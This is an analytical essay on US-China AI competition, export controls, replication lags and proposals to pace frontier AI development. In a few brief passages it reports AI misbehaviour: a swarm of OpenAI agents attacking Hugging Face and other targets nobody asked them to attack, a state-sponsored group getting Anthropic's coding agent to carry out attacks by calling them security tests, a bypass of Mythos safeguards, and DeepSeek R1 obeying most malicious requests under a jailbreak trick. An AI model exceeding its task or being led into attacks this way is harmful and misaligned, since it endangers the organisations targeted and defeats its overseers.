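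The United States restricted the designers of the Sunway chips in 2019 and more Chinese supercomputing centres in 2021. By then China had largely stopped submitting its best machines to the list. Two of them had reportedly passed an exaflop by 2021, before the American machine Frontier became the first to do so officially. A Chinese team won the same prize again in 2021 for work on one of the two, so that machine certainly existed. But without official results, nobody outside China can say reliably who has led since. The restrictions may have slowed China, and they probably also gave it a reason to hide its progress.

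### Bombs have a threshold

The United States tried to deny the Soviet Union both the materials for an atomic bomb and the knowledge of how to build one. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, set out to buy up the world's rich uranium ore. He thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949 American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

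| Type of bomb | First American test | First Soviet test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 months |
| Thermonuclear, by any design | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| Thermonuclear, two-stage | November 1952 | November 1955 | 37 months |

The shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet project. Soviet troops found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb's design, later recalled that it had saved about a year. But the Soviet Union also mined poorer ore in Central Asia and Eastern Europe, which Groves had assumed would be unusable. Secrecy failed too, because spies supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway judges that without them the first Soviet test would have come in 1951 or 1952. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes the CoCom embargo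 as America's response to a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, so it came too late to prevent the first bomb.

The second delay, for the hydrogen bomb, was shorter whichever Soviet bomb is counted. The bomb of August 1953 got most of its energy from fission and was far weaker than the American device, so the two-stage bomb of 1955 is the fairer comparison. By that measure, the delay fell only from 49 months to 37. By then the Soviet Union had reactors, uranium mines and experienced physicists. Its scientists had been working on thermonuclear designs since the 1940s, so it no longer had to wait for an American test before starting. Denying an input works less well the second time if the rival has since learned to produce it.

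The first Soviet bomb closely copied a four-year-old design, but it could still destroy a city, however much better American bombs became. By 1962 the United States had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet a few dozen Soviet warheads would have been enough to devastate the largest American cities. Denial can delay a rival from reaching the point where it can do that much damage, but most of the advantage disappears afterwards. Computing had no such point. A four-year-old computer design would have left its owner behind, so the Soviet Union could improve its machines every year and remain at a disadvantage.

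### How AI chips compare

| | Soviet computers | Chinese supercomputers | Soviet bombs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target move? | Yes | Yes | Little, past the threshold | Yes, very fast |
| Can the rival copy from outside? | Software easily, hardware slowly | It used its own processor design | Yes, through spies | Designs partly, manufacturing hardly |
| Are there substitutes? | Poor ones | Good enough to lead | Poorer uranium ore | Slower Chinese chips |
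| How much does scale matter? | A lot for the economy, less for the army | About 41,000 processors were enough | A few bombs are enough | A leading model may need millions |

AI chips most resemble Soviet computers in how quickly the best hardware improves. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) find that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a Soviet-style lag of seven years would leave a country with chips about 30 times slower than the best. They also estimate that recent changes to the export rules could cut the gap between the chips America withholds and those it lets China buy from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold, or from roughly six and a half years of progress to two and a half.

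Models are much easier to copy than chips. The Soviet bloc needed seven years to reproduce an IBM computer, while Chinese developers have matched American models in months, partly by training on those models' outputs. The calculation that explains the Soviet lag implies that a follower that copies this quickly will stay close even if its chips are far behind. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that China is also better at using foreign technology than the Soviet Union was, though they think it shares some of the same organisational problems.

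Restrictions can encourage a country to develop substitutes. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 American rule that limited exports to China of goods with military uses. The affected Chinese firms raised their research spending by 49 percent and their patenting by 41 percent compared with firms whose imports had narrowly escaped the rule. More research doesn't guarantee an equally good product, but these firms had a stronger incentive to develop one than Soviet factories usually had.

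The biggest difference from TaihuLight is scale. TaihuLight was a single government project that needed about 41,000 processors and could discard many more, whereas Huawei already makes over a million AI chips a year and still can't meet demand. Low volume also slowed the Soviet Union's progress. The CIA estimated that the Soviets made between a hundredth and a thousandth as many microprocessors as the non-Communist world, which gave their engineers fewer chances to find the faults that ruined chips. This is less of a handicap for China because Huawei makes far more chips.

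The CIA also thought that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, and that everyone else faced shortages. China could likewise give its best AI project priority for chips, but that project would need an enormous number of them.

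## What happens to the lag when AI progress speeds up?

When AI improves faster on both sides, the follower reaches each milestone sooner after the leader, even if the capability gap between them stays the same or grows. Chinese developers took 18 months to match GPT-4 but only about five to match one of OpenAI's best models of early 2026, and that shorter lag doesn't by itself show that they are catching up.

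### Replication windows since GPT-4

In the table's first seven rows, the match is the first Chinese model to equal or beat the American one on the ECI, based on scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. An overall ECI score is only a rough guide to a single skill such as coding. The last column gives the capability gap on the day of the match, measured from the best American model then available.

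| American model | First Chinese match | Window, months | Gap that day, ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general ability), March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 18 | 8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning), September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 | 3 |
| o1 (reasoning), December 2024 | Qwen3-Thinking, July 2025 | 7 | 3 |
| o3 (reasoning), April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5 (general ability), August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8 | 8 |
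| Gemini 3 Pro (general ability), November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (coding), February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 | 5 |
| Mythos Preview (finding some software bugs), April 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 2 | – |
| Mythos Preview (hacking in general), April 2026 | GLM-5.3, by end of September 2026 | 6 at most | – |

The windows have clearly shortened since GPT-4, but whether they have shortened since 2024 depends on which model the count starts from. From o3 onwards, the ECI windows fall steadily from nine months to five, but from o1-preview they start at four months and get longer. One Chinese release can also close several windows at once. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to pass GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, so that single release produced windows of 7.1, 5.3 and 4.4 months.

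A fairer test uses every American model that set a new ECI record. Chinese developers had matched ten of these since September 2024, and the average window was six and a half months for both the first five and the last five. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, still had no Chinese match on 1 September, so including it would probably not lower the recent average by much. If a Chinese model within one point counts as a match, the window falls to 15 months for GPT-4 and to under seven for o3.

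The evidence for the two cybersecurity rows is weaker. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says researchers found GLM-5.2 as good as Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. The security company Semgrep also found that GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some tests. Opus 4.8 had been out for 19 days, so the window on those tests was under three weeks.

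A month later, Chinese models fell far behind American ones on a harder test, in which the British and American institutes measured browser attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, and GLM-5.2 did worse than Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Chinese models had matched Mythos at finding some bugs in June but were still far behind at exploiting them in July.

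*Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Anthropic put GLM-5.3's hacking abilities in the same class as those of Mythos. Anthropic has no commercial reason to flatter a rival, but a dangerous Chinese open-weight model helps its case for tighter controls. Its claim is roughly consistent with the lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI later measured for the same model in cybersecurity.

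### When both sides speed up

By the lag formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is 10.9 months behind if effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year on both sides. Suppose both sides begin to make three years' progress every year. Effective compute then grows by 12.6 × 12.6 × 12.6, or about 2,000-fold, each year:

```
before:  12 × ln 10 / ln 12.6   = 10.9 months
after:   12 × ln 10 / ln 2,000  =  3.6 months
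```

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The follower still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, so it is about 15 ECI points behind before and after the speedup. The lag is shorter only because the leader now gains those 15 points in a third of the time.

Something similar seems to have happened when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by six ECI points a year before them and has risen by 14 a year since. A nine-point gap that took 18 months to cross at the old pace takes just under eight at the new one. Most of the fall in China's lag, from 18 months for GPT-4 to a recent average of six and a half, could therefore have happened without China narrowing the gap in points. GPT-4 was also an unusually large jump that American companies took almost a year to beat, so China's lag in matching it was probably longer than normal for the time.

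The gaps in the table support this reading. Between January and May 2026 the windows shortened from nine months to six, but the gap on the day of the match grew from seven points to eight. It then fell to five with Kimi K3. But a gap on a single day depends heavily on who released a model last. Qwen2.5-72B was eight points behind when it came out, but a week earlier, before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, it would have been one point behind.

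### When only the leader speeds up

In another hypothetical example, the leader's effective compute starts growing 25.2-fold a year while the follower's continues to grow 12.6-fold. The leader begins with ten times as much as the follower, and that ratio doubles every year.

| Time since the leader sped up | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Capability gap, ECI points | Measured lag, months | Months until the follower reaches the leader's present level |
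|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10× | 15 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 6 months | 14× | 17 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 1 year | 20× | 19 | 11.1 | 14.2 |
| 2 years | 40× | 24 | 13.7 | 17.5 |
| 3 years | 80× | 28 | 16.3 | 20.8 |

For most of the first year the measured lag doesn't change, even though the leader is pulling away. The lag looks back to the date when the leader was as good as the follower is today, and until month 10.9 that date falls before the speed-up, so the leader's faster progress doesn't enter the calculation. Once the follower passes the level at which the leader sped up, the lag begins to grow:

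```
months added per month = 1 - ln 12.6 / ln 25.2 = 0.21
```

The capability gap starts to widen immediately, which makes it a better early warning than the lag. The quantity in the last column also changes immediately, but nobody can measure it directly because it depends on how fast the follower will improve.

Growth of 25.2-fold is only 27 percent faster than growth of 12.6-fold when measured by the logarithm, which is the measure that matters for the lag. If the leader doubled its pace on that measure and the follower didn't, the lag would stay at 10.9 months for the first 10.9 months. It would then grow by half a month every month, reaching about 17 months two years after the speedup.

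### Has the leader sped up?

The best evidence on this comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

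METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included all developers' models, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Neither figure shows whether Chinese developers have sped up.

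On Epoch AI's public index, a single straight line fits the record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, with no obvious second acceleration. No model released between early June and mid-August beat Fable 5. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Both accounts could be right if companies hadn't yet released the models that benefited most from AI's help. Amodei was arguing for slower development, including at his own company, so he wasn't simply advertising.

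With a lag of about six months, a speed-up at American companies alone, starting in October 2025, should have begun to lengthen the measured lag around April 2026. The windows that closed in May and July show no sign of this. A speed-up that began last summer wouldn't show until early 2027, so it is too soon to rule one out.

A general speed-up would also make it harder to judge whether the export controls are working. If everyone moved 1.4 times as fast, a six-month lag would fall to 4.3 months. That could hide the effect of the November rule on rented compute, which by the earlier estimate should add just under two months to the lag. The lag in 2027 might then look unchanged even though the rule had worked and the capability gap had grown.

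### Does a lead compound?

Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At the near end, AI companies use AI to write code and make chips run more efficiently, as they have for years. At the far end, which Rhodium calls "full" self-improvement, models would build their successors without human help. That isn't possible yet but may be close. Rhodium thinks the central question for American policy is whether full self-improvement would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have more gradual effects.

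Anthropic expects the lead to compound. It argues that as models take over more of the research, a company with more chips finds better methods, builds better models with them, and uses those models for the next round of research.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who didn't work on its assessment, sets out the arithmetic in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If the supply of chips grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress means that methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Research also needs experiments, which thinking faster doesn't provide. In a simple model where labour and compute for experiments matter equally,

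```
research output = √(labour × compute for experiments)
```

so tripling the output without extra compute takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that staff informally report.

Under the same formula, automation could favour the side with more chips. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has as many good researchers as its American rival but a tenth of the compute for experiments. It would produce about a third as much research. If AI then took over the researchers' work, labour would depend on chips too, so the Chinese laboratory would have a tenth of both the labour and the compute, and would produce a tenth as much. In the past, a country short of chips could partly compensate by training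 more people, but automation would remove much of that advantage.

But a rival that does a tenth of the research won't necessarily keep falling further behind. If new ideas become harder to find at a fast enough rate, the leader's advantage in methods settles at a fixed multiple, and the lag grows for a while and then stops. Otherwise, the advantage keeps increasing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That favours Anthropic's view, but it describes one company over about a year.

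The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply after reading METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. Barring a deliberate slowdown, they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

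If they are right, the decisive period would fall when America could have the twelvefold advantage in chips that Rhodium expects from strict enforcement. The controls would then have to work for only a year or two, and China's chip industry in the 2030s would matter much less. But the group's forecasts rely heavily on the METR assessment, so they provide little independent evidence that METR is right. Several of the group's simpler methods, which just extend recent trends, also put the superhuman researcher in late 2027 or mid-2028.

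### The case for gradual effects

Jensen Huang rejects the idea of a runaway process. In July he told Axios (2026) that Washington should stop letting "science fiction" about AI influence policy. In September he described recursive self-improvement as reasonable engineering methods, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and complained that some people were weaponizing the term. He added that a company still has to test a product before releasing it, however it was made (龙, in *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠*).

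Huang's argument, which suits his business, doesn't rule out compounding, because ordinary methods can compound if each makes the next easier to find. Testing delays a product's release, but a laboratory can use the model for its own research in the meantime. His better argument is that using a technology well matters more than inventing it. 林 (2026) reports in *黄仁勋播客现场突然接到特朗普电话，怒斥AI末日论纯属瞎编* that Huang pointed to an earlier industrial revolution, when the great inventors were in Europe but America gained the most by applying their work. If that holds for AI, a country with a compounding lead in research might still gain a disappointingly small lead in other areas.

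Epoch AI, a better-informed sceptic, wrote in April 2026 that the research gains from AI were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing. It expected that to change within a few years, and warned that the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed fixed. METR's later findings suggest that the change came sooner than Epoch expected.

If the effects do come slowly, the objection that controls build up China's chip industry gets stronger. Mueller's *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* makes this objection, citing a $47 billion Chinese government chip fund launched in May 2024. Money spent on factories takes years to produce chips, so the fund matters far more if the race is still open in 2035 than if someone wins it in 2028.

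The effect on the lag depends largely on why the leader speeds up. If the cause is a method that anyone can copy, Chinese developers will soon speed up as well, and the lag in months will shrink. If the cause is the quality of the leader's own models, the follower won't speed up in the same way until its models are equally good. Suppose the frontier is rising by 14 points a year, the pace doubles every six months, and the follower stays six months behind. The gap in points would still grow, from about seven to 14 after six months and 28 after a year.

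### How fast can anyone copy?

Some parts of copying don't speed up just because the frontier does. At the present pace of 14 points a year, the frontier rises by about 3.5 points during the three months that Epoch AI allows for a new training run. At twice that pace, it would rise by about seven points.

The earlier case of a follower that learns every method seven months late shows how much this can matter. Suppose progress doubles on both sides, entirely because methods improve faster:

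| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lag from having a tenth of the compute | 10.9 months | 5.5 months |
| Lag from getting methods late | 3.0 months | 5.0 months |
| Total lag | 13.9 months | 10.5 months |
| Capability gap | 19 points | 29 points |

The time between the leader and the follower reaching each milestone has fallen by more than three months, but the follower is now ten points further behind. The seven-month delay leaves it further behind because the leader discovers more in seven months than it used to. These figures assume the delay stays the same. AI could shorten it by helping the follower read papers, guess at missing details and write code. A follower can also save time by training an existing model further instead of starting again, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into R1.

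Experiments and training runs take time and chips, however fast the AI that designs them can think. These limits also apply to the leader, so they would slow any compounding of its gains. But the leader can start a new run as soon as it has a better idea, while the follower first has to find out that the idea exists.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Leaders can slow copying further by restricting access to their best models. Epoch AI points out that a company can't easily distil a model that only selected customers can use. If the follower lost the threefold saving assumed earlier, the lag would grow from 5.7 months to 10.9. The real effect would be smaller, since the follower could still train on the best public models.

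Rivals can learn that a model is possible even when they can't use it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has done something, others are more willing to put effort into it. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview but announced what the model could do. If Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3, a Chinese company reached the same class of hacking ability within six months of that announcement, and about seven months after Anthropic's employees first had the model.

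A company could also keep the achievement secret, so outsiders wouldn't know that the replication window had begun. If the company used its best models mainly for research, it could pull far ahead without any change in the public rankings.

Anthropic already keeps some of what it knows about speeding up research secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". One would expect this from a company that takes compounding seriously, but it prevents outsiders from checking most of the evidence that progress there is accelerating.

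A company that doesn't sell its best model earns less money to spend on chips, and a rival may release something just as good. The public got a model of similar ability only nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. But if AI research becomes much more valuable when AI does it, companies might keep their chips and best models for research instead of serving customers.

Spies could undo much of this. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and maybe the model itself. With a stolen model, a Chinese laboratory could catch up overnight. But if it had only a tenth as many chips as the American company, it could run only about a tenth as many copies to do the next round of research, and would probably have to steal those results too.

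## Does a small, steady lag count as success or failure?

Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. Whether that is enough time depends on what the United States wants to do with it. Seven months is ample for a team that needs one month to repair a web browser, but too short for a research programme that needs three years to make AI safe. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, argues in *The Race to What?* (2026) that a higher place in a general ranking matters only if it changes what one country can do to the other, for example by allowing cyberattacks that the victim can't detect or recover from.

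### Time for defenders

The limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the clearest attempt so far to use a lead, because it let selected partners fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic says Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs that month as in an average month of 2025. The partners had about two months before Chinese models caught up at finding some bugs, and perhaps six months before those models caught up at hacking in general.

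A head start like this helps only defenders who finish in time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates the chance that a defender deploys its protection before a rival gets an equivalent model. He treats both times as random. If the rival instead always arrives after a lag of *L* months, and defenders take *d* months on average, his formula becomes

```
share of defenders protected in time = 1 - e^(-L / d)
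```

Commey's illustrative value for *d* is 4.8 months. The second column of results uses an invented figure for slower organisations.

| Lag | Protected in time, if defenders take 4.8 months on average | If they take 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 34% | 15% |
| 5 months | 65% | 34% |
| 7 months | 77% | 44% |
| 18 months | 98% | 78% |

A seven-month lag is therefore fairly good for companies that can update their software quickly. It does much less for a hospital or a small local authority with old equipment and few technical staff.

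The choice of partners matters too. Commey points out that restricting a model can delay defenders more than the most capable attackers. A foreign intelligence service might steal the model, distil it or buy access through a middleman, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project can do none of these.

The US government also interrupted the head start. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that on 12 June, after someone reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department told the company to get a licence before providing them to any foreign person, even one living in America. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and foreign customers got Fable back on 1 July.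 Some defenders in allied countries thus lost two or three weeks of a head start that was six months at most.

A rival that lags far behind in building models may still be able to use the leader's. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The group had told the model that the attacks were security tests, and the model carried out most of the work involved.

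### Armies adopt slowly, or perhaps not

For a military, the useful lead runs from the day one side has a working system in the field to the day the other does:

```
exclusive use = lag + rival's adoption time - own adoption time
```

Anthropic expects armies to put new AI capabilities into the field within weeks. If so, a seven-month lag gives the leader about seven months of exclusive use. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, expects adoption to take much longer. He writes in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons.

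If adoption takes five years, a rival that adopts AI 12 percent faster cancels a seven-month lead. But Ding doesn't expect China to be faster. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds China worse than the United States at sharing technology between civilian and military organisations. On his evidence, America's lead in using AI could be longer than its lead in building it, for reasons mostly unrelated to chip controls. His examples come from older technologies, though, and an AI system that can install and test itself might spread much faster than electric motors did.

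### When everyone can download it

A lag can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but can't prevent it. Suppose an American company builds a model in January 2027 that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and restricts access to it. With a seven-month lag, a Chinese company has an equally capable model in August. If that company releases the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, including people neither government would trust with it.

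Chinese models have also had weaker safeguards. CAISI found that a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8 percent for American models. Skilled users can remove even better safeguards, but as Commey notes, such safeguards could deter casual misusers, who gain most from an open release because they had no other way to get such a model.

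Chip controls do little here once the model exists, because the danger comes from people outside China as much as from the Chinese government. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to encryption in the 1990s. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but researchers published the methods, programmers shared the software, and the government had largely given up on the restrictions by 2000.

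Chinese companies might stop releasing their best models, which could lengthen the lag for the public even if it stayed the same for Beijing. Anthropic wrote in May that they seemed to be moving that way, but two months later Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. As long as such releases continue, a seven-month lag gives a government that wants to keep dangerous abilities out of reach about seven months' warning, which is useful only if somebody uses it to prepare.

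### The same model, but fewer copies

Lennart Heim argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that the lag is the wrong way to judge the controls. He compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but can't make it in large numbers or try many new designs at once. Similarly, a country short of chips can gather enough for one excellent model but may still be unable to run it for millions of users, support many competing laboratories or sell AI services abroad.

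Heim thinks of AI systems as virtual employees. He estimated in 2025 that America had about ten times as much compute as China, so if both countries had equally good models, America could employ about ten times as many of these virtual employees in drug research, logistics, robotics and AI research. He expected Chinese models to catch up that year. They didn't on the broader indices, but his argument would still hold if they had.

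Matching the leader's research can even make the shortage of copies worse. Parrack imagines that China spends half its compute on research and that America, with nine times as much in total, spends the same amount:

```
compute left for use = (9 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 17 to 1
```

The research uses half of China's chips and about 6 percent of America's. A follower that tries hard to shorten the lag may therefore have very few chips left to use the result.

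More efficient models reduce this disadvantage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how Chinese labs have concentrated on making models cheaper to run. If a Chinese model needed a third as much compute per answer, and American companies didn't achieve the same savings, the ratio would fall from 17 to about six.

The number of AI copies a country can run matters more for some tasks than for others. Running a large economy on AI takes many copies, as does searching all of a country's software for weaknesses. Parrack suggests that America could field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. But an attacker may need only one copy to succeed, and a terrorist seeking instructions needs only one answer. A government can also use less computing power in a crisis than the national total, since most American chips belong to companies with customers to serve.

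By Heim's standard, the controls could succeed even without a lag, and could fail with a one-year lag if China had enough chips to use slightly older models everywhere.

### Cheap and good enough

Customers don't need the best model if an older one is good enough, so American companies can charge extra only for what Chinese models can't yet do. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres with older chips across poorer countries, offering models that are second-best but cheap.

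Compute limits how many foreign customers a Chinese company can serve, but open weights partly get around this. A bank in Brazil can run a Chinese model on its own Nvidia chips, which the model's developer might not have been allowed to buy. The developer gains users and influence, though it may earn very little. American companies also offer Chinese models to their customers. Ding mentions that the search company Perplexity lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

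Anthropic says that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than the best closed ones. Anthropic competes with those models, but its claim is plausible because a coding agent's mistake can easily cost a business more than it saves by using a cheaper model.

Reliable access also affects the choice. After the June directive, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski see a precedent in satellite navigation. The United States could deny others the use of GPS, so Russia, China and even Europe, an ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. A foreign government might reasonably prefer a model seven months older if nobody can take it away. China could stop releasing new models, but it can't recall the ones people have already downloaded.

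### A lead to spend on safety

Dario Amodei has long seen another use for the lead, which is to give America time to make AI safer. In his interview with Schneider in early 2025, he accepted that China would jump ahead if America simply slowed down, so he suggested using something like export controls to create a margin. If America were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months of that on safety, though he admitted this might not work.

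Six months is a quarter of two years. A quarter of a seven-month lead is less than eight weeks.

Amodei returned to the idea in his essay of September 2026. By then he believed that AI companies had to slow down, partly because AI was speeding up its own development. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

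- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, and to check that everyone complies.

As Bauschard summarises the essay, Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if democracies slowed down more. To protect that lead, he also asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to stop smuggling and remote access.

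Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. According to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), he said in his second essay that America's lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Even with a twelve-month lead, America would have to give up all of it to get the shortest delay he had in mind.

### Fourteen days, or ninety

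*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law, though Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the training or deployment of models whose safety hadn't kept up with their abilities. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using that model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

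Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated what these waits would achieve. The figures are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, and he assumes the waits apply throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

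| Wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The delays add up because each new model can't help build the next one until its own delay is over. The six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime.

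A lead that stayed at seven months would cover any of these delays, though the longest would use up most of it. But a general speed-up in AI progress shortens the lag, so the leader would have less time for delay just when AI was advancing fastest and a month of caution was most useful.

Several critics thought the proposals too timid. Häggström had earlier compared AI companies to a driver speeding through fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei to be offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revised the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He optimistically assumes that it would take six more generations of Claude models to reach the dangerous level, so the waits would total 12 weeks.

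Lifland welcomed the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. On this view, export controls could not plausibly produce a long enough lag, so they can at best support an agreement.

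*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. It also supports the three chip-control bills that Amodei backs. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues instead that any slowdown helps Beijing.

### How long can a leader wait?

Amodei's rule that a leader can slow down only by the size of its lead is a little too strict. In the earlier example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute was 5.3 months behind if copying and distillation cut the compute it needed to a third. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would catch up after 5.3 months. It would then have no stronger model to learn from, so without that reduction it would not pass the leader until month 10.2. If the leader paused for slightly longer than its lead, China would therefore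 draw level but not yet move ahead.

The follower might also slow down when the leader does. *America First*, a self-described speculative essay on pacing, suggests that if open models depend heavily on progress at American laboratories, coordination among those laboratories could slow everyone and preserve their lead. American companies could also publish new capabilities more slowly while continuing to work on them internally, which would preserve their lead but give up part of the slowdown.

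Parrack thinks America's real advantage is not its research lead of a few months but its compute, which would take China years to match. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally good models. If it gave up its whole seven-month lead for safety and then resumed at full speed, it would gain 0.9 months on its rival every month and be seven months ahead again after about eight months.

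That would mean America could use up its lead and later regain it, provided that the compute gap lasted, China did not pool its chips in one project, and the leader noticed in time that its lead had gone. Parrack adds that rushing also causes setbacks. OpenAI had to pause work and cancel a release after its agents misbehaved, and he puts the time lost to this and to failed training runs at weeks to months.

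OpenAI has suggested a limit based on ability rather than time. On 30 November 2026, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better.

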